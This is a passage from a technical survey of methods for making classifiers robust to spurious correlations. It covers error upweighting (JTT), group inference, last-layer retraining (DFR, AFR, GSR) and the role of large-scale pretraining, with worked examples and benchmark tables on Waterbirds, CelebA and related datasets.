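Stopping the first network later would probably not help. Nam and colleagues point to earlier evidence that networks fit randomly labeled examples late in training, as they do counterexamples to an easy correlation. Real counterexamples have something in common, such as the shape of a waterbird, whereas the network has to memorize mislabeled images one by one. The minority images would therefore tend to leave the error set before the mislabeled ones.

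A smaller λ limits the damage but also weakens the correction. The loss alone cannot distinguish a surprising image from a mislabeled one, but a person looking at the error set often could. With a few hundred images, checking them by hand may be worth the time.

### The group labels needed for tuning

JTT's two main settings, T and λ, interact with the learning rate and the strength of regularization. Liu and colleagues used T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA. They chose these values by measuring worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes, but fell when it trained for much less or much longer.

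Tuning for average rather than worst-group validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA to 62.5% and 40.6% for JTT and to 44.1% and 24.4% for LfF. All four results are lower than those of ERM tuned with group labels. Average accuracy mostly reflects performance on majority examples, so tuning for it favors weaker regularization and longer training, which let a network memorize the exceptions.

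The validation set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with a tenth of the original validation set, or 119 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. A random twentieth would contain only about seven waterbirds on land, too few for a reliable estimate. On CelebA, a twentieth was 993 images, and accuracy did not drop.

JTT therefore saves most of the annotation work, but someone still has to identify the spurious feature first.

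### Turning errors and clusters into groups

JTT treats all errors alike, but a first model can also provide explicit group labels for a method such as Group DRO. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) tries to divide the training data so that the first model's predictions are as inconsistent as possible across the parts. A common way to measure inconsistency is to multiply all the model's raw outputs by a number a and check, in each part of the data, whether a small change from a = 1 would lower the loss.

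Suppose a model always gives the class suggested by the background a probability of 0.95, and the background is right for 95% of the images. Over the whole dataset, or any random half of it, the slope of the loss at a = 1 is about zero, because the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The slope is −0.15 on the images where the background is right, so more confidence would lower the loss there, and +2.80 on the images where it is wrong, so less confidence would lower the loss there. The division with the largest squared slopes therefore separates the images that fit the correlation from those that break it.

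GEORGE clusters the representations of an ERM network within each class and treats the clusters as groups. This can work on Waterbirds because the representations strongly reflect the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* shows pairs of images with quite different-looking birds that a trained ResNet50 represents as very similar because the backgrounds match. The same happens in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

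In that paper's comparison, EIIL and GEORGE had worst-group accuracies of 77.2% and 76.2% on Waterbirds without group labels, while ERM with balanced classes reached 81.2%. On Colored-MNIST, where the correlation was much stronger, EIIL and GEORGE did much better than ERM with balanced classes, with 72.8% and 76.4% against 56.6%. Garg and colleagues report a higher 87.3% for EIIL on Waterbirds, with group labels for validation. The two EIIL figures for Waterbirds come from different experiments, but the gap between them resembles the one for JTT.

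Another method, XRM, trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses each one's confident mistakes on the other half. A network cannot have memorized images it was not trained on, so these mistakes should depend less on when training stops. If a few group labels are available, the first model can train on them directly instead. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one such method, SSA, which predicts the groups of the remaining examples and then applies Group DRO.

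In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) try to name the spurious feature. They start with a list of concepts, such as "bed" or "tree", generate pictures of each and find the corresponding direction in the network's representation. They then cluster the training images within each class and combine the clusters into several environments. If training on some environments would make the network treat beds as evidence for cats but training on others would not, "bed" is probably spurious.

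The method then blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs, so that beds no longer predict cats. Wu and colleagues report improving on the best earlier methods by 7.5% in an object recognition task and 9.6% in classifying skin lesions. A user can inspect the concepts more easily than a list of errors, but the spurious feature has to be among the candidate concepts.

### Latent groups and prototype margins

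Methods that infer groups usually discard them after training, but Garg and colleagues keep them as part of the network, which they call a neural classification tree. After an initial round of training, they split each class into an "easy" branch for the images the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for those it misclassified. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the branches can be split again. A final prediction might be "waterbird, hard", from which the user can tell that the image resembles those the network misclassified in the first round.

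The hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, but only 47% of the minority group in a skin-lesion dataset. Garg and colleagues choose the tree's depth based on the lowest validation accuracy among the inferred groups, which requires no group labels. They report that this accuracy closely tracks the true worst-group accuracy and that the tree matches or approaches the best existing methods.

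Garg and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for separate branches. In a simple model where the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core one, a single classifier that is equally accurate on both groups has to ignore the spurious feature, and its error rate is 15.9%. Two classifiers that use the feature in opposite directions have an error rate of only 1.3%. But this assumes that every image reaches the right classifier. At test time the network has to infer the branch from the image, and it can repeat the original mistake of confusing a waterbird on land with an easy landbird. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on how accurately the network assigns images to branches.

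*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the images into two environments without a separate first model. It averages the representations of each class to obtain a prototype. An image's margin is how much closer it is to its own class's prototype than to the other's. Images with a margin below the median form one environment, and the rest form the other. Training then penalizes a network whose predictions are inconsistent between the two, using the same kind of measure as in the EIIL example.

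Splitting at the median prevents either environment from being tiny, but it also limits the contrast between them. On Waterbirds, each half has about 2,400 images, so even if all 240 minority images were in the low-margin half, they would make up only 10% of it. The background would match the label for 90% of the images in that half, compared with 100% in the other.

Wang and colleagues first use group labels after this stage. They save several versions of the network during training, refit the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. They argue that choosing a version before the refit can discard the best representation because its last layer is poor. Across four datasets, average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best other method with the same access to group labels. The comparison uses published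 results from experiments with different protocols, which may explain part of the three-point lead.

### What difficulty scores measure

Whether a model misclassifies a training example is one measure of the example's difficulty. Others include its average loss over training and EL2N, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label early in training. Researchers use such scores to pick small, informative subsets of large datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* argues that when a spurious feature is present, these scores mostly reflect that feature.

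The argument uses a very wide network with separate parts for the core and spurious features. Let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the two features and α the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Early in training, the score for the correct class changes at a rate proportional to

β_c + β_s(2α − 1) for majority examples, and β_c − β_s(2α − 1) for minority examples

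With β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.95, these rates are 2.8 and −0.8, so every majority example soon has a loss below log 2, the loss of a coin flip, and every minority example has a loss above it. Judged by loss, a typical waterbird on land therefore appears harder than an unusual-looking waterbird on water.

The conclusion follows partly from this version of the model's assumption that the core feature is equally strong in every example. The paper also analyzes a version in which the strength varies, and there the loss on a minority image can fall from the start if its bird is clear enough, so the scores partly reflect the core feature.

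A score that tracks the background is useful for JTT but a problem for someone who wants to know which birds are hard to recognize, so the paper computes two scores. It trains a first network while repeatedly upweighting the examples with the lowest loss, which makes the network rely on the spurious feature, as in LfF. It then trains a second network with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to the second's outputs. For a waterbird on water, this addition already favors the correct class, so the second network has little left to learn from the background. The two scores for an example are its average loss under each network.

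The method first selects examples with a high spurious score, then fills the remaining places with examples that cover a range of core scores. An ordinary network is then trained on this subset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for four image datasets, using 10% subsets.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored-MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, classes balanced | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
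| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| 10% with the highest EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| 10% balanced with group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Choosing the most difficult images by EL2N works well on Waterbirds, as expected if the score identifies mismatched backgrounds, but badly on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. The two-score method does well on all four, and the paper lists it as using no group labels in training or validation. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds is 92.8%, about five points below the network trained on all images.

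A 10% subset happens to suit Waterbirds. It contains about 480 images, so the 240 minority images would fill half of it if they all had high spurious scores. This can't explain the Colored-MNIST result, because only 0.5% of that dataset's training images break the correlation, and they can make up at most 5% of the subset.

### No informative errors under complete correlation

If the spurious feature agrees with every label, ρ is 1 and Garg and colleagues' formula gives a minority share of zero, whatever ε is. A first network that relies on the background either makes no errors or misclassifies images that are blurry, unusual or mislabeled. Repeating those images cannot teach a second network that waterbirds also appear on land. Nam and colleagues state that they assume counterexamples exist.

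Inferring groups does not avoid the problem. No matter how ProME divides the images into two environments, the background always predicts the label correctly in both. In EIIL, more confidence in the background lowers the loss in every possible subset. Wu and colleagues concede that if every cat in the training set is on a bed, their method cannot tell whether the cat or the bed is the core feature.

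JTT did worse than random guessing in the worst group on Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds-CC, which has no minority images in training. It still did better than ERM, perhaps because the error set contained more of the rarer class.

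## Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and JTT train a whole network to rely less on the spurious feature, but changing only the last layer may be enough. A classifier's last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If the representation describes both the bird and the background, and the only fault is that the last layer gives the background too much weight, refitting that layer solves the problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* and called the method deep feature reweighting (DFR).

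### How deep feature reweighting works

1. Train a network by ERM on the training set, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and compute the representation of each example in a smaller held-out dataset that has group labels.
3. Keep all the held-out examples from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced subset by logistic regression.
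5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the resulting weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues used each benchmark's validation set as the held-out data. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each fit uses 532. A ResNet50 represents an image by 2,048 numbers, so the new layer has enough weights to fit 532 labels perfectly even if it uses the wrong features. DFR therefore adds an L1 penalty, λ Σ|wⱼ|, to the loss. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the layer ignores the corresponding numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the penalty's strength λ, the only hyperparameter, on half of the validation set and then refitted the layer on all of it.

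The held-out data matters because the network may have memorized its training images, which would make them of little use for learning how to weight the features for new images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data gave clearly worse results.

### An example with two features

Suppose a representation contains only two numbers, c and s, each +1 or −1. The core feature c matches the label (also +1 or −1) in 90% of examples. The spurious feature s matches it in 95% of the training examples, and the two features make their errors independently. If the classes are equally common, logistic regression gives each feature a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right. These weights are ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.2 for c and ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.9 for s, so the score is

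2.2c + 2.9s

When the features conflict, the model's prediction agrees with s because s has the larger weight. In balanced data, s is right only half the time, so refitting gives it a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and leaves the weight of c at 2.2.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of training data | Original last layer | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | Correct | Correct |
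| Right | Wrong | 4.5% | Wrong | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | 9.5% | Correct | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | Wrong | Wrong |

The original layer misclassifies all the minority examples, in which s indicates the wrong class, although c indicates the right class for 90% of them. Refitting raises accuracy on these examples to 90% but lowers accuracy on the training distribution from 95% to 90%. That loss is unavoidable here because s helps as long as the correlation holds.

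A real network is more complicated than this sum, but the sum describes its behavior on Waterbirds fairly well. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network each bird without its background and each background without its bird, and the two scores added up to roughly the score for the complete picture.

### Accuracy gained and lost

The table gives test accuracy in percent for the same kind of network before and after DFR, and published figures for Group DRO. The CivilComments results use the version of the dataset with separate identities.

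| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO without needing group labels for the training set. But it trains on the validation set's group labels, which most methods use only to choose hyperparameters. SSA also trains on them, and its worst-group accuracy averages 81.3% over the four datasets, compared with 81.5% for DFR.

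Retraining only the last layer also takes less compute than tuning Group DRO, which requires training the whole network many times. Once the representations have been computed, fitting a new last layer on 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single graphics card.

### Does ERM already learn the core feature?

DFR can only reweight features that the representation already contains, so its success suggests that ERM networks learn core features even when they hardly use them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by training networks on different versions of the dataset and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain gray. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

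| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without counterexamples recognized birds on gray backgrounds almost as well as one trained without misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to predict the background and the bird was the spurious feature. When bird and background were completely correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The network had relied on the birds this time, so it does not rely on backgrounds in every task.

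But these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted a last layer to a pretrained ResNet50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, and training the network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. The Waterbirds results are therefore weak evidence about what ERM learns from data with a spurious correlation. On CelebA and the other datasets they tried, training on the task itself improved the features of every network.

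Experiments that start from random weights are more informative. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet on images like those of MNIST-CIFAR, with a 0 or 1 above a second picture that determines the label. The second picture was a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They then tested whether a linear classifier, fitted to the representation using balanced data, could recover the second picture's class.

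When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the linear classifier came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the second picture alone. When the top digit always matched the label, the original networks scored 0% in their worst group. The classifier still did well on the handwritten digits and the clothing, but not on the vehicles.

Even the network that did well on clothing may not have learned anything about clothes. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on images of zeros and ones, then fitted a last layer to the second picture in the same way. The control reached 92.5% on the handwritten 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. Under complete correlation, only the network trained with 7s and 9s clearly beat its control, reaching 99%. The networks trained with clothing and vehicles did about as well as their controls.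 So the evidence that ERM learns the core feature is strong when the training data contains a few counterexamples, but weak when it contains none.

### What robust training changes

If ERM's features are good enough, the gains from methods such as Group DRO may come from a better last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of a Group DRO network went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points once DFR had refitted the last layer.

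Refitting did not improve the best Group DRO networks on most datasets, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. It did help Group DRO networks that had trained for too long. DFR recovered much of the worst-group accuracy they had lost during training, so these networks still contained information about the core feature.

Regularization, which Group DRO depends on, also seems to act mainly on the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues trained ERM networks on CelebA with different L2 penalties. The network with no penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after it.

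Other choices did change the features. One form of data augmentation erases a random rectangle from each training image. On Waterbirds, this lowered accuracy after DFR, probably because a rectangle can easily cover the whole bird but seldom the whole background. A network's average accuracy before DFR best predicted its worst-group accuracy afterward. The two rose together almost linearly on every dataset except the chest X-rays, across dozens of architectures and pretraining methods.

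### Incomplete and entangled representations

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) challenges the claim that retraining the last layer is enough. One reason for doubt is that the representation may be incomplete, as it apparently was for cars and trucks under complete correlation. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives a theoretical example using a two-layer convolutional network, measuring how closely each unit's weights align with the core and spurious features. Alignment with the spurious feature grows quickly during training, while alignment with the core feature hardly changes. A new last layer would then have little information about the core feature to use. The theorem covers a much simpler network than a pretrained ResNet50, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how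 often it does.

A representation can also contain the core feature in a form that a linear layer cannot use. Suppose that the network combines the two features from the earlier example into a single number, h = c + 2s, and that c now always equals the label.

| Label | Spurious feature s | h |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | +3 |

Each group has its own value of h, so h contains enough information to classify every group. But the labels alternate along the line, and a linear layer can split the line at only one point. It therefore misclassifies at least one group completely, even when retrained on balanced data. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the network has turned the core feature into a slab. A last layer with hidden units could separate the groups, although it would need more labeled examples.

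Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, while people go by shape. Researchers measure this with images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An ordinary ResNet50 followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on images altered to remove their normal textures, this rose to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised the share to 81.4%, so refitting only the last layer achieved about a fifth of that gain.

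### Retraining with fewer group labels

DFR needs a group label for every example in the held-out set. Shikai Qiu, Potapczynski, Izmailov and Wilson introduced automatic feature reweighting (AFR) in 2023 to avoid this. AFR sets aside part of the training set, trains a network by ERM on the rest and refits the last layer on the part it set aside. Examples that the first network finds difficult count more in the refit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the weight of example i as proportional to

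β · exp(−γ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct class, and β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The constant γ sets how strongly the weights favor difficult examples. With γ = 0, the formula only balances the classes.

Suppose γ = 4 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 when the background matches the bird and 0.1 when it does not. Each mismatched image then gets e³·⁴, or about 30, times the weight of a matched one. If mismatched images make up 5% of the held-out set, they receive about 61% of the total weight, ignoring class balancing.

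AFR uses the same clue as JTT but, like XRM, takes it from examples the network has not trained on, so it does not depend on early stopping. Like JTT, it gives mislabeled examples large weights, and tuning γ for worst-group accuracy requires group labels.

LaBonte and colleagues' method, SELF, selects examples instead of weighting them. It picks held-out examples on which the ERM network disagrees with a second model, such as a copy saved early in training. An early copy probably relies more on the simple feature, so the two models should disagree most often where the features conflict. SELF then refits the last layer on the selected examples with the classes balanced.

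*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists SELF as using no group labels and reports its worst-group accuracy as 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. That equals DFR on Waterbirds but is about 4 points lower on the other two. Like DFR, both methods need counterexamples in the held-out data, and there are none if that data comes from a training set where the correlation is complete.

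### Why retraining seemed to work on unbalanced data

LaBonte and colleagues reported that refitting the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set was an ordinary part of the training set, with the classes balanced but not the groups. They called this a "free lunch". The two-feature example would show no such gain, because s is still right 95% of the time in the held-out data and so gets the same weight of 2.9.

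Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class can shrink toward their average late in training. Majority examples dominate that average, so the last layer would be biased toward them. Held-out examples do not collapse, because the network never trained on them. Refitting the last layer on held-out examples by gradient descent would move its boundary toward the one farthest from the nearest points, and that boundary might ignore the spurious feature.

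They tested each step of this explanation. To detect collapse, they measured the ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between class averages, which should approach zero if collapse occurs. Computing it exactly for the ResNet50 would have required about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it with random vectors, using about 2 megabytes. Even after more than three times the usual amount of training, the ratio had not approached zero on any of four datasets.

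The second step failed too. After ten times the usual number of retraining steps, the last layer was still far from the boundary that the theory predicts. The distance between a group's held-out examples and the boundary also did not reliably predict the group's test accuracy. The correlations were at most 0.53, and close to zero on CivilComments.

Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM networks on the held-out examples. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced.

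A retrained network performed much like an ERM network trained entirely on data with the same balance as the held-out set. The correlation between their accuracies averaged more than 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. A transformer gave similar results on the two image datasets.

This explains most of the "free lunch". On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues retrained on half of the validation set, where the groups are much better balanced than in training. On CelebA and CivilComments, they started from networks trained by repeatedly sampling the rarer class, which Hill and colleagues found can severely damage worst-group accuracy. Retraining repaired that damage, so the improvement looked larger than it would have against a well-trained baseline. With no balancing at any stage, retraining either made no clear difference or made results worse.

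Some of the effect remains unexplained. Three combinations of balancing methods, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, did better than every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter.

The held-out set does not have to be perfectly balanced. In the two-feature example, held-out data with a spurious ratio of r gives s a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)). When r is below 0.9, this weight is smaller than the core feature's 2.2, so the classifier follows c whenever the two features conflict. For example, a ratio of 0.8 gives s a weight of 1.4 and raises minority accuracy to 90%. AFR's example weights can therefore work even if they only roughly balance the groups.

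### How much weight a small class needs

Giving rare examples more weight, instead of subsampling the common ones, uses all the held-out data. The effect of such weights fades in a network that can fit all its training data, but they still work when only the last layer is retrained, because a single layer often cannot fit all the held-out examples. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) calculate how large the weights should be.

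Their analysis concerns classes rather than groups. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, n examples are available for retraining, and the rarer class makes up a share π of them. The usual choice is to weight the rare class by the ratio of the class sizes, R = (1 − π)/π. For a squared-error loss, Stromberg and colleagues find that the weight that equalizes the two error rates is

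R + (R − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), with δ = d/n

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, R is 4. With five examples per dimension (δ = 0.2), the formula gives a weight of 7. As the amount of data grows, δ approaches zero and the weight approaches 4. The extra weight presumably compensates for overfitting, which is worse for the class with fewer examples.

The formula holds only when δ is smaller than 2π, meaning a balanced subsample would contain more examples than there are dimensions. Beyond that point, no weight makes the two classes' error rates equal, and the rare class's error rate is always higher.

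Weighting also beats subsampling in this model. If each class average lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes, the formulas give an error rate of 5.5% with a weight of 7, compared with 9.1% with subsampling.

To apply the formula to a real network, we need a value for d, and the width of the last layer is much too large. Stromberg and colleagues instead count the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the representations, which they acknowledge is a rough method. They found only three such directions for a network that recognizes straight hair in CelebA. With 20 retraining examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight did much better on the worse class. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are almost the same, and neither was the best in practice.

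It is unclear whether this advantage carries over to groups. When Hill and colleagues compared ways of balancing the groups for DFR on CelebA, subsampling consistently beat both weighting and repeated sampling. They did not use Stromberg and colleagues' formula, so larger weights might have done better. However, the theory behind that formula does not cover data with a spurious feature.

### Weights for individual examples

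Qiao and colleagues' method, group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), learns a weight for each example used to retrain the last layer. It sets aside about a tenth of the training set for this step and trains a network by ERM on the rest. It then refits the last layer on the weighted examples, measures each group's loss on half of a small validation set with group labels, adjusts the weights and repeats. It uses the other half of the validation set to choose the best version. The examples that train the last layer need no group labels.

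To adjust the weights, GSR has to predict how a small increase in one example's weight would change the loss on the group-labeled examples. Retraining for every example would take too long, so it uses an estimate called the influence function:

influence of example i = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the group-labeled examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the retraining loss. Suppose the last layer has a single weight, with ∇ℓᵢ = −1, H = 4 and ∇L = −2. Increasing the example's importance by a small amount ε would raise the fitted weight by ε/4 and change the group-labeled loss by −2 × ε/4 = −ε/2. The influence is negative, which means the example helps reduce the group-labeled loss, so GSR increases its importance.

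GSR computes these influences separately for each group and combines them using weights that rise with the group's loss, as in Group DRO. The matrix H is manageable for one layer but would be far too large for a whole network. The formula requires the refit to have a single best solution, which an L2 penalty ensures.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. GSR and DFR use the same number of group labels.

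| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| GSR without H | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

Most of GSR's one-point average gain over DFR comes from MultiNLI, and GSR is slightly worse on CelebA. DFR always makes the groups equal in size, whereas in Qiao and colleagues' best models the groups had unequal total weight on every dataset. This difference may explain the gain on MultiNLI, where Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

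GSR also tolerates wrong labels well, which are a serious problem for methods that upweight errors. Qiao and colleagues changed up to 40% of the class labels in the data used for retraining, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. GSR gave most mislabeled minority examples weights close to zero, because fitting them would have increased the loss on the group-labeled set. That set had no wrong labels in this experiment, so when annotation time is limited, it makes sense to check that set first.

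## Whether large-scale pretraining removes the need for diversification

Most image classifiers today start from a network pretrained on a large general dataset, which is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task's own examples. Some argue that if the pretraining data is varied enough, the network already represents shape, texture, background and much else, so no special loss is needed to make it learn complex features. On this view, one only has to choose among the features it has, by refitting the last layer or writing a suitable prompt.

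The argument that large-scale pretraining removes the need for diversification combines two claims. The first is that the pretrained representation contains the core feature, and the second is that ordinary fine-tuning or prompting produces a classifier that uses it. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### What pretrained representations contain

The strongest results in favor of pretraining come from Izmailov and colleagues, who used DFR to refit the last layers of dozens of networks. One was a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on the roughly 22,000 classes of ImageNet-22k. Its features gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% on Waterbirds without any training on that dataset. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer raised this only to 94.3%. On CelebA, an even larger ConvNeXt reached 88.3% without training on that dataset,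 the same as DFR achieved with a ResNet50 trained on it. The best network trained on CelebA reached 92.2%.

The Waterbirds figure is less impressive than it looks because ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the same bird species. FMoW is a harder test. The model must classify satellite images into 62 types of building and land use, and the groups are regions of the world. A small ConvNeXt, fine-tuned and then refitted with DFR, reached 50.6% accuracy in its worst region. That beat the best published result at the time, 47.6%, but the model still misclassified about half the images from that region.

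Izmailov and colleagues also compared different starting points for the same ResNet50: random weights, ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet, and three methods that pretrain without labels. The randomly initialized network was not competitive on Waterbirds and FMoW, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues had found the same in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, where a network with no pretraining reached 85% accuracy on the worst CelebA group after DFR. CelebA has far more training images than Waterbirds, so pretraining probably matters most when the task's own data is too small for the network to learn the core feature. For text, Izmailov and colleagues report that pretraining was crucial on MultiNLI but the choice of pretraining text mattered less.

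### Features that one training run leaves out

A network pretrained on a large dataset may still lack useful features, because training does not reinforce a feature that adds nothing to the ones the network already has. Suppose texture and shape each identify every dog in the pretraining data. Once the network uses texture, also using shape does not lower the loss, and the usual penalty on large weights tends to erase the shape feature. Its absence becomes visible only on a new task where texture doesn't help.

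Zhang and Bottou (2022) tested this idea in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* by training several ResNet50s on ImageNet with different random seeds. They concatenated the networks' representations and fitted a linear classifier to the result. If separate runs kept the same information, the concatenated representation would be no more useful than one equally large network's. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and on two new tasks, iNaturalist 2018 (species of plants and animals) and CIFAR-100.

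| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One ResNet50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four ResNet50s, trained as one network | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four ResNet50s, trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten ResNet50s, trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

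The wide network did as well as the joined networks on ImageNet, but on iNaturalist it scored 8 points lower than four separately trained networks, despite having four times as many parameters. When the same four networks were trained together as one, they lost more than half of their advantage over a single ResNet50. Size therefore doesn't explain the result, and each run must have kept features that the others dropped.

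A smaller experiment suggests that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, is one cause. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 94.9% accuracy on that dataset with weight decay and 91.4% without it. But when Zhang and Bottou reused the network's features for CIFAR-100, accuracy was 49.7% with the features learned without weight decay and 29.2% with those learned with it. Tuning pretraining for the best accuracy on the pretraining task may therefore discard features that a later task needs.

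ImageNet has many features of similar difficulty, so separate runs can learn different ones. But random restarts do not help with a harder feature that every run ignores, as Shah and colleagues found. Zhang and Bottou's comparison also measures transfer to new classes rather than robustness to a spurious correlation. ImageNet has about a million images, far fewer than the datasets used to train current models, so the loss from relying on a single run may be smaller with those larger datasets.

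### The same features can support different classifiers

Even when a pretrained representation contains all the relevant features, it does not determine which ones a classifier will weight most. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that gradient descent on the same frozen features can find linear classifiers with very different worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds.

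The gap between having a feature and using it is clearer on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on it in the ordinary way, and the best worst-group accuracy was 51%. After DFR, the best was 92.2%. Idrissi and colleagues had obtained 79.7% from ERM by tuning it with group labels, so part of this difference comes from tuning. On Waterbirds, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning of a large ConvNeXt gave 88.9%, not far below what Group DRO achieves with a ResNet50. This is the best evidence that stronger pretraining can sometimes make a remedy nearly unnecessary.

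CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. In this zero-shot classification, it compares an image with short captions, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and chooses the caption that fits best. This uses no task-specific training data, so the classifier can't pick up that data's bias. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which sorts the images of each class by how strongly they show its spurious features, supports this. It found that CLIP became significantly less robust when a linear layer fitted to ImageNet classified its image features. The image encoder had not changed, so the loss of robustness must have come from the new layer.

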